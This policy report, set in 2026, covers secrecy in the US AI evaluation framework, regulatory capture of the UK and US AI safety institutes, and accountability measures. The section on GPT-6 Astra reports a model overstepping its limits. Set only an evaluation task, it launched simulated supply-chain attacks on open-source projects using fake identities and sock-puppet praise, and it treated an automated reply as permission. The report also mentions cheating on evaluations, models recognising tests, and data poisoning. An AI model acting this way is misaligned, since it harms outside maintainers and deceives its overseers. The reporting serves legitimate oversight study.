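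Formal requests have revealed less than the leaks. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they were almost entirely blacked out and revealed little beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished.

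### The case for secrecy

The White House gave Semafor no reason for withholding the framework, but defenders of the secrecy could offer three. If the government published the threshold and the models above it, criminals would know which models were worth stealing or jailbreaking. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score just below the threshold. Published test questions would also end up in training data, so a high score might show only that the model had been trained on the answers.

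Companies also tell testers more when they expect the information to stay confidential. Anthropic would have been much less likely to share its content rules and known faults if a competitor could later read them.

Some tests also depend on knowledge the government can't reveal. The NSA may know which flaws a foreign hacking group exploits and which American networks the group has tried to enter. A test that copies those attacks is more realistic than one a civilian agency could write from public information, but anyone who read the test could learn what the NSA knows. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish again, still considers the NSA's expertise critical.

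These are good reasons to keep tests secret, and to protect what companies hand over and probably the exact threshold. But they give very little reason to hide how a company applies for a review, who decides the outcome or how long it takes.

### The case against

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that a government test should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If a model later fails, the test should also help the businesses using it tell whether they set it up badly or the model had a flaw that testers had missed. In Londoño's view, a secret review does neither, because outsiders cannot check whether the evaluators were competent or their assumptions were sound.

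This criticism is strongest for the order that took Fable offline, the government decision that is hardest to explain. A published assessment could have shown whether the order was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

On 9 September, 28 organisations made a similar case in a letter to the president, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but want it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also want Congress to see the framework while it writes its own AI laws.

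The letter's signatories also worry about competition. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around them, while one that doesn't may never volunteer for review, as Semafor's sources feared. Smaller and open-weight developers told Nolan's publication, Fortune, that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this its main objection. The advantage is probably real but smaller than these critics suggest, because some smaller companies were at the August meeting, the large ones left without a copy of the rules, and open-weight developers avoid a delay of up to 30 days.

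The more serious worry is favouritism, because early access is valuable to a bank or a security company, especially if its rivals have to wait. After the export controls, the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again before others. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government has not published their names or how it chose them. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and released it broadly after the administration gave it what Axios called the green light.

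The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president gives one political party early access before an election, or delays a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and none of the critics has shown that favouritism decided a review. But under the present rules, critics would struggle to detect favouritism, and an honest official would find it just as hard to prove there was none.

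### What needs to be secret

Even Protect Democracy, which is suing for disclosure, accepts some secrecy. Its lawsuit seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for granting or refusing access, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold. Londoño would also publish the criteria used in the evaluations.

| Information | Keep it secret? | Why |
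|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Yes | Developers could train on them, and some contain intelligence |
| A flaw that attackers could exploit | Until the developer repairs it | Publication would help attackers first |
| Model weights and company designs | Yes | Thieves and competitors could use them |
| Exact hacking threshold | Probably | Developers could aim just below it |
| Written definition of a covered model | No | Companies need to know whether to apply |
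| Participating companies | No | A name reveals nothing about how to attack |
| Procedures, deadlines and decision-makers | No | They contain no technical detail |
| How officials choose trusted partners | No | Outsiders need this to detect favouritism |
| Names of trusted partners | Perhaps, until the model's public release | Thieves might target a partner with weak security |
| Overall test results | Only briefly, if at all | The public can use a result without the attack behind it |

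The hardest decision is whether to publish the names of the trusted partners. A water company with early access to a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target, and it may not protect the model as well as the developer does. Officials could publish the selection criteria now and the names once everyone has the model.

The government has already shown that it can publish results safely. The Kimi K3 assessment gave the scores, named the tests and explained their limits, but contained no working attack. AISI has done the same for closed American models.

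### Getting a warning out

If the American reviewers had tested the hospital agent before its release and found that hidden text in a letter could make it reveal passwords, they would presumably have told the developer. The order provides for sharing assessments from the benchmark with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't mention hospitals, state governments or allies.

In the same order, Trump told CISA to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital could use such a model to look for weak points in its network. But the hospital would waste time searching its old servers if the problem was the agent giving away passwords.

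Classification slows a warning because officials can normally share classified findings only with people who have security clearance, and few hospital managers have it. To warn the rest, someone has to write an unclassified version and get approval to release it. That delay is tolerable during a planned review but could be too long during a weekend attack. It may also be unclear who can approve the warning, because several offices are involved and none is in charge.

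The NSA's involvement doesn't have to cause this delay. Britain's NCSC is part of an intelligence agency too, and it issued public advice almost as soon as AISI had its Zero Energy results. In the United States, CISA would be the natural agency to pass on a warning, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

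The order did create one channel for urgent information. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched on 14 July, collects reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs. Secrecy makes sense there because attackers would otherwise exploit a flaw before its maker had a fix. But a clearinghouse for software flaws may not be the right place to report dangerous behavior in an AI model, and hospitals may have to stop using part of a model long before anyone can repair it. Protect Democracy also points out that outsiders don't know whether GOLD EAGLE accepts reports of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

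State governments have another reason to want the findings. California's emergency office receives incident reports from developers, but without the federal testers' findings, it can't easily tell a new danger from one that federal officials already understand. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting the lawsuit, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

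Allies don't know whether they can be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) raised the question in August, but the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. Conner still listed it as open in October, along with whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If AISI has its own access to the model, it can test the agent and warn English hospitals itself. It would have had to wait for Washington during the 17 days in September when the White House asked companies to keep new models from it.

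The reviewers could avoid much of this delay by preparing an unclassified page on each model before its release. The page would list what the model can do, which uses are risky and which functions to switch off first, and the developer could check it for trade secrets during the review. The reviewers would also need to give the developer a phone number to call at night. Unless officials have handed out copies of the framework since August, an engineer who needs to know whom to tell may have to rely on the memory of a colleague who was at the meeting.

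## Are the institutes captured by the companies they test?

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether government testers have become too close to the companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "regulatory capture" as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under that definition, a good decision that a company argued for isn't capture. Critics often use the term more loosely, for any friendly contact between officials and industry.

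The US regulator of offshore drilling was a textbook case of capture. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. According to *Regulatory Capture* (2026), investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and had approved inspection reports without proper scrutiny. The Obama administration abolished the agency and split its work among three new ones.

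For an AI safety institute, comparable evidence would show that staff had softened a finding after a company complained, held back a warning until after a product launch, or dropped a test because a developer disliked it. There is no public example of any of these. But the institutes don't publish their drafts or their correspondence with developers, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if one had occurred.

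### What researchers have found

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies were influencing American AI policy. The experts worked in government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What it means |
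|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives argue their case at meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release mostly flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige |
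| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape how journalists cover AI |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

Metcalf's 2025 paper in *AI & Society* is more about the rules themselves. According to Longterm Wiki, it argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful companies can exploit it for economic or political advantage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related argument using the story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers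 would be large developers, which can afford compulsory tests that might ruin a small rival.

This argument applies only weakly to AISI and CAISI now, because neither can require a test. It would be much stronger if a government turned their voluntary guidance into law, since the companies that helped write the guidance would already comply with it.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence and looked for them in 100 news articles on AI regulation. Researchers had picked 25 of the articles from their own reading, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around the law. Ten involved prominent people moving between government and industry, including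 six in the United States and three in Britain.

The total is less precise than it sounds. Two people labelled each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 cases they had chosen no mechanism in common before they discussed their differences. The list also includes mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do, that a company can use without changing any official's decision. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs, so their study is more useful as a catalogue of what to look for.

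### Access and staff

An institute with no right to demand models has to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape control, says that companies trust AISI enough to let it test models before release, a level of access no other independent body has achieved. It repeats Araujo and colleagues' concern about capture and adds that such closeness can reduce willingness to pursue tougher enforcement.

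Access to models matters to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for recruitment as well as testing. The institute lists "priority access to top models" among the things that support its staff. If a developer withdrew, AISI would lose part of what persuades researchers to accept a government salary, and the developer could no longer say that government experts had examined its newest model. AISI works with several developers, so no single one can shut it down by leaving.

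Many of the institutes' experts come from the companies whose models they test. Before becoming AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving led a team at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind, as he explains in *Why I joined AISI*. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before the U.S. Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Staffing an institute without such people would be hard. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry.

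Institute staff who used to work for developers may trust their old colleagues too readily, but they also know which questions to ask and which answers are evasive. The risk of capture is probably greater with testers who hope to work for a company they test, because they have a reason not to annoy it.

The US institute reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic during Elizabeth Kelly's year as its first director. She left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) and later went to work for Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that she gave Anthropic better terms than OpenAI, and neither agreement was binding. But the case shows why people worry about capture, since the same person can negotiate for the government and then join the company on the other side.

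Britain has similar cases involving more senior political figures. Matt Clifford, who drafted the government's AI action plan and advised two prime ministers, joined Anthropic in a senior role a year after leaving Downing Street, according to AInauten. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up AISI, also works with Anthropic. openDemocracy complains that Clifford has the mobile number of every senior politician and official who matters, and that he gained this access while he was supposed to be promoting British companies. According to City AM, such moves are a particular problem in Britain partly because its pool of talent is small.

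Neither Sunak nor Clifford tested models for AISI, so their moves don't show that its results are biased. The moves may still matter if AISI has to persuade ministers to act against Anthropic. Not everyone who leaves AISI joins a company. Irving, for example, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit alignment research organisation. A few well-known cases can't show how common either path is among ordinary testers.

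Direct payments are a weaker concern. Taxpayers fund AISI, and Google DeepMind does not pay for its tests, though Microsoft and OpenAI help fund AISI's alignment programme. Some government posts depend on outside money, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, and companies can help pay for them. At the early American institute, Rob Reich was on loan from Stanford, not from a company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports a possible conflict of interest among White House staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor, but those staff were hired in 2021 and 2022, before either institute existed.

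### Shared assumptions, information and research

Companies were involved in AISI from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institutes and the companies still worry about many of the same dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Araujo and colleagues report that some critics think a narrow focus on safety could neglect fairness and bias.

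The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that government interest in extreme risks strengthened officials' ties with AI companies, and that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. One of its examples is Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also became an outside evaluator for the US institute. Scale AI might therefore assess models made by its own customers.

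But officials have their own reasons to worry about biological weapons, and would probably want AI models tested for that risk even if no company had suggested it. AISI also studies problems that are awkward for companies selling chatbots today. In April 2026 it reported that how users phrase their messages affects how much models flatter them, and in June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. So the companies may have influenced AISI's priorities without controlling them.

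Institutes have a harder time working around a company's control of information. When AISI investigated Mythos 5's attack on real targets, it lacked the details of Anthropic's training that it needed to test its own explanation. Companies can also give their own account of a shared result. In its account of the same incident, OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The point is fair, since AISI had identified this as a possible cause, but it also draws attention away from what OpenAI's model did.

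Research partnerships could influence an institute more gradually. AISI has them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. If a partner supplies the models or data, AISI can more easily study questions that the partner likes. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had a similar fear about universities. But joint work can also produce findings that are bad news for all developers, including the partner. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data, may be easier than researchers had believed.

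### Is there anything to capture?

Companies usually try to capture an agency because it can hurt them. The agency that oversaw offshore drilling inspected rigs, whereas AISI and CAISI can't fine a developer or delay a release. Defenders of the institutes can therefore argue that a company would gain very little from influencing them.

This is partly right. A company has less reason to corrupt a tester whose advice it can ignore, and it can already refuse to take part. But companies care about more than orders and fines. AISI's reassurance is also valuable to them, and OpenAI has used it. If AISI says a company's safeguards are stronger, journalists and customers may worry less, even if AISI meant only that they were stronger than before.

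The institutes also influence people who do have power. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister. Holding both roles helps warnings reach Downing Street quickly, but it also means that any bias in AISI's view of a company could affect government policy. AISI's advice on best practice may eventually become the basis for formal standards, so a company that shaped the advice could also have shaped those standards.

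Capture can also mean that rules are never made, which is what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. A government that already has impressive testers may feel less pressure to pass a law. Britain has repeatedly put off its AI bill. No evidence shows that AISI caused or wanted the delay, but ministers can point to AISI when asked what they are doing about AI. An institute could therefore help companies avoid regulation even if it reported every test result honestly.

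### The GPT-6 Astra finding

UK AISI's published findings are the best available evidence on whether it protects companies. One of the most damaging appeared on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. After the July incident, AISI tested whether OpenAI's new model would attack outsiders in the same way. It ran the tests before the model's release, with the cyber classifiers off. This time another AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing could reach the real internet.

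AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but in 29.2% of runs the model carried out a full attack on an open-source project outside the task (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI gave it fewer tests.

In a typical run, Astra chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities to submit it for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first, presumably to gain trust, or praised its own code from other accounts. In some runs it also argued against reviewers who had spotted the problem.

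Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written the message.

AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to cause an attack and told Astra explicitly that anything not on the list of targets was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), so a customer could reduce the danger by writing clearer instructions but couldn't eliminate it. The main limitation, Constantin reports, is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

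OpenAI's own alignment evaluations were more favourable, showing that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be true, because average behaviour across many situations can improve while behaviour in one gets much worse. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary might easily have missed the kind of failure AISI found.

AISI published this result with a 32-page report and a headline that named the model. A captured institute would have had good excuses not to publish, because the attacks were simulated, the model might have known that, and OpenAI had contrary evidence. AISI also seems to have kept its access afterwards, since it was still publishing new results on OpenAI's models on 1 December.

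AISI's timing was less impressive, because its own report came more than three weeks after OpenAI launched the model in early September. The company had not hidden AISI's result, which Gooding reported at the launch in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But during those weeks, customers had to decide whether to use the model without AISI's full account of how often the model attacked or how far clearer instructions would help. It isn't clear whether AISI needed the time to finish its analysis or had agreed to wait.

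### Signs of deference

AISI has published other unwelcome results, including cheating by models in all its cyber evaluations and an automated way to defeat the best-defended models. But outsiders see only what it chooses to publish, so they can't tell whether it also holds results that would embarrass a company more.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI named the Chinese model and gave its scores but left the leading American models anonymous, which may be a sign of deference. The institutes may have wanted to protect the American companies, respect CAISI's confidentiality terms, or follow the White House's preference. Only the first reason would suggest capture by industry, and only if the omission harmed the public.

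CAISI's record is harder to judge because it has published so little about American models. White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would count as capture only if industry had influenced the decision, and the public evidence doesn't show that it had. Meta had not signed a testing agreement by June 2026 because it was legally free to refuse. This is a serious weakness in voluntary testing, but Congress is responsible for it rather than CAISI.

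The public also knows of CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable's safeguards only through Anthropic. That opinion may well be right, but because CAISI has published nothing about it, readers can't tell whether it had criticisms as well.

AISI depends on companies in ways that could lead to capture, but its published results are mostly evidence against it. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether CAISI has been captured.

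### Control by the government

Some of the strongest pressure on the institutes in 2026 came from politicians, most clearly over CAISI's leadership. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Collin Burns as director because officials were concerned about Burns's past work for Anthropic. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder version, in which the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still starting the job.

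CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The head of NIST then became CAISI's acting director as well.

A government could reasonably bar anyone who has recently worked for a frontier developer from running the body that tests it. But Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. If officials apply that restriction only to companies the White House dislikes, it won't prevent capture, and the institute's staff will learn which companies are out of favor.

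The dispute began over military use. As Brookings explains, the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "all lawful use" of AI models, which would have ended Anthropic's negotiated limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

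By late April, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around the label, according to Axios. The model had become too useful for the government to ignore. In June the government reversed course again and forced Fable and Mythos 5 offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes that confrontation partly to personality clashes. A White House official said the government's "hands were tied".

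In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked". Two days later, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a supply chain risk. At least one of these assessments was not purely technical. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so a tester there who found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model that week would have known that the secretary preferred a favorable result.

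In the United States, the evidence of political interference with the testers is much stronger than the evidence that companies control them, though there is no public evidence that CAISI changed a result for political reasons. The worry that the tests serve military purposes is more speculative. A test that identifies the model best at breaking into networks can help defenders, but it can also help an intelligence agency choose a model for attacks. CAISI shares its findings with the NSA, and AISI has a similar link to British intelligence through the NCSC. Secrecy in both countries makes it hard to know how officials use the findings.

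Companies can also become dependent on the government. A developer that needs government contracts and wants to avoid another export order may agree to requests that have little to do with safety, such as sharing more about its customers than it wants to or restricting a model because an official is annoyed. Birhane and colleagues treat government and industry as partners in capture. The government's treatment of Anthropic doesn't fit that description well, though a company that stayed on better terms with the White House might find the arrangement comfortable.

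### Why a crisis makes both problems worse

During a normal evaluation, AISI can check a company's claims, ask for another version of the model and take a few weeks to write up the results. In an emergency, it may have to advise a minister within hours, using logs that only the company holds. The company's engineers can then influence the advice without lying, by first answering the questions that have reassuring answers.

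Early official estimates put the Deepwater Horizon leak in the Gulf of Mexico at between 1,000 and 5,000 barrels of oil a day, when the oil company BP controlled much of the evidence from the seabed. Government scientists later concluded that it had been more than 50,000. Even officials independent of BP would have struggled to estimate the flow, because they couldn't see the well for themselves.

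The people best able to challenge a developer during an AI crisis will probably be testers who have worked with its engineers for months and may be their former colleagues. That familiarity makes a fast response possible and will usually be a good thing. But a tester who is unsure whether a model is safe may give a friend the benefit of the doubt, especially if a false alarm would disconnect hundreds of hospitals and cause the institute to lose access to the next model.

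Politicians can also exploit haste. In June, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic a day after Amazon's warning. That left too little time for an independent assessment that could have contradicted officials who already distrusted Anthropic. Secrecy adds to the danger because journalists, rival experts and legislators can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

Suppose that on the Sunday of the hospital attack, an AISI tester tells the health secretary that the agent can stay online, and on Monday another hospital loses its records. The tester may have trusted the developer too much, worried about losing access, guessed what the health secretary wanted to hear, or made an honest mistake under pressure. Without a record of the evidence and of who spoke to whom, an inquiry might never find out which.

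## To whom do the institutes answer, and what would make them more accountable?

In ordinary times, AISI and CAISI answer mainly to the politicians who run their departments. An inquiry into the hospital attack would need the power to demand documents and question the testers. A British minister can set up a public inquiry with that power, but the minister who decides whether to hold one might have taken the testers' advice.

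### Authority and trust

People may accept a public body's work because a legislature gave it the job, so voters can change the job by electing different legislators. They may also accept it because the body has earned their trust with sound work that anyone can check. The EU's AI Office has legal authority but has barely begun to use it, and AISI relies on trust in its published tests. CAISI has no statute and has published little work on American models.

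Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated AISI and five other arrangements on six criteria from political theory, using a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost rated AISI's legitimacy "strained", mainly because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, moving from AI safety in general towards national security and leaving out bias and discrimination.

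The missing statute is a weaker reason to doubt AISI's legitimacy than it looks. Rost considers an arrangement legitimate if it offers public reasons that the people subject to its decisions could reasonably accept. AISI gives no orders, and it explains its methods at length. Even on Rost's own ratings, a vote in a legislature isn't enough to secure legitimacy. Rost calls the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, but rates it as strained on legitimacy and puts it below AISI on accountability.

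The shifting mandate is a better reason, because a future minister who disliked a finding could narrow the mandate again without asking Parliament. Much of AISI's older work continued after it changed its name, but nothing obliged ministers to let it continue. Rost adds that nothing would replace AISI if it lost political support.

These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost accepts that others could reasonably disagree about the borderline ones. Rost's supporting claim that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing is also out of date, because CAISI tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July 2026.

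Rost's most practical point is that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to show AISI a model before release. In September 2026, the public learned from journalists that Anthropic had not submitted two models. AISI could publish a list of the models it had asked for and not received. The only significant downside would be some lost goodwill.

### Who checks the institutes now

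In Britain, the science and technology secretary controls AISI's budget and remit. A committee of MPs can question the minister and AISI's leaders and publish its conclusions, but it can't order them to change anything. The National Audit Office can examine whether AISI spends its money well, though its auditors would struggle to judge the quality of technical work such as jailbreak tests. Courts can review whether public bodies have acted lawfully, but AISI only publishes findings and gives advice, so it makes few decisions that anyone could challenge.

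In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This sequence is defensible for rules on developers, since most of the companies are American and could more easily avoid a purely British law. It is much harder to defend for AISI itself, because Parliament could give the institute a legal basis and a duty to publish without waiting for any other country.

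In the United States, Congress can influence CAISI through its budget, which was at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June to write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

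Individual members of Congress have less influence. Budd and Khanna could write to the administration about CAISI's silence, but their letters did not oblige anyone to answer. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will hold those chairs when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

The more immediate problem is that it is no longer clear who runs CAISI. In November it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its staff have also been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News, which makes oversight much harder. If a tester softens a finding after a phone call from the White House, a congressional committee may not know about the call or whom to ask about it.

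### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main answer to the incidents of summer 2026 was to have companies check themselves. On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
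- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The government's December statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had signed for xAI.

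Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that they already disagree about how much the accord achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

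The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the president's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
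| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Some of the wording is loose. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

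A bigger weakness is that each company sets its own standards. Each will hire its auditor by the end of December and settle its minimum standards a month later, so the auditor may end up checking whether the company has followed its own rules. That is still useful, because companies do break their own rules, but an auditor could approve a company whose standards were too low. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show them to CAISI or the public.

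Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments like this one would fall short. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and called for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

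### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord by promising to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have heard in May that agents were reaching the internet from a sealed test, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. AISI and CAISI had much less chance of noticing because they usually see a model close to its release.

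Anthropic has since worked with Accenture, a consulting firm, to set up a full evaluation business. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluators. They also fear that evaluation on a company's own terms will come to seem normal. Several of them have an interest here because they work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation. Their fear is still reasonable, because a company can withdraw the employee-like access it grants an evaluator.

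Embedding outsiders also creates security risks. In May 2026 the defence think tank RUSI brought together about 40 experts from AI companies, evaluators and policy institutions to discuss access to frontier models. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* lists stolen login details, leaked trade secrets and deliberate misuse among the risks. The participants suggested limiting each person's permissions to their role, dividing sensitive duties between people, and monitoring evaluators' activity. They didn't think companies could avoid the problem by keeping evaluators outside. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators may need to see a model's raw reasoning and internal workings, which are among the most attractive targets for theft.

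### Who should choose the referee?

Under several American proposals, a government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI systems. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition between verifiers will keep their methods up to date.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these proposals, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The same objection applies to the auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord.

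A licence helps if the government is willing to revoke it. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues also list California's SB 813 as enacted in September, although AI Frontiers had described an earlier version as having failed. That version would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the enacted law, California will approve verifiers but won't require any developer to use one.

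A more direct solution is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the verifier, so that a verifier wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues discuss this kind of funding. This arrangement would make the market somewhat less flexible, and someone would have to ensure that the public body was itself independent.

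AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to examine the model carefully and charge a reckless developer more. Insurance works best for fairly common harms that victims can sue over. A catastrophe is harder to insure because the damage could exceed what the insurer can pay, and there are few past losses from which to calculate a price. Insurance also wouldn't help the health secretary on the Sunday of the hospital attack, unless the insurer had already made the developer fix the flaw.

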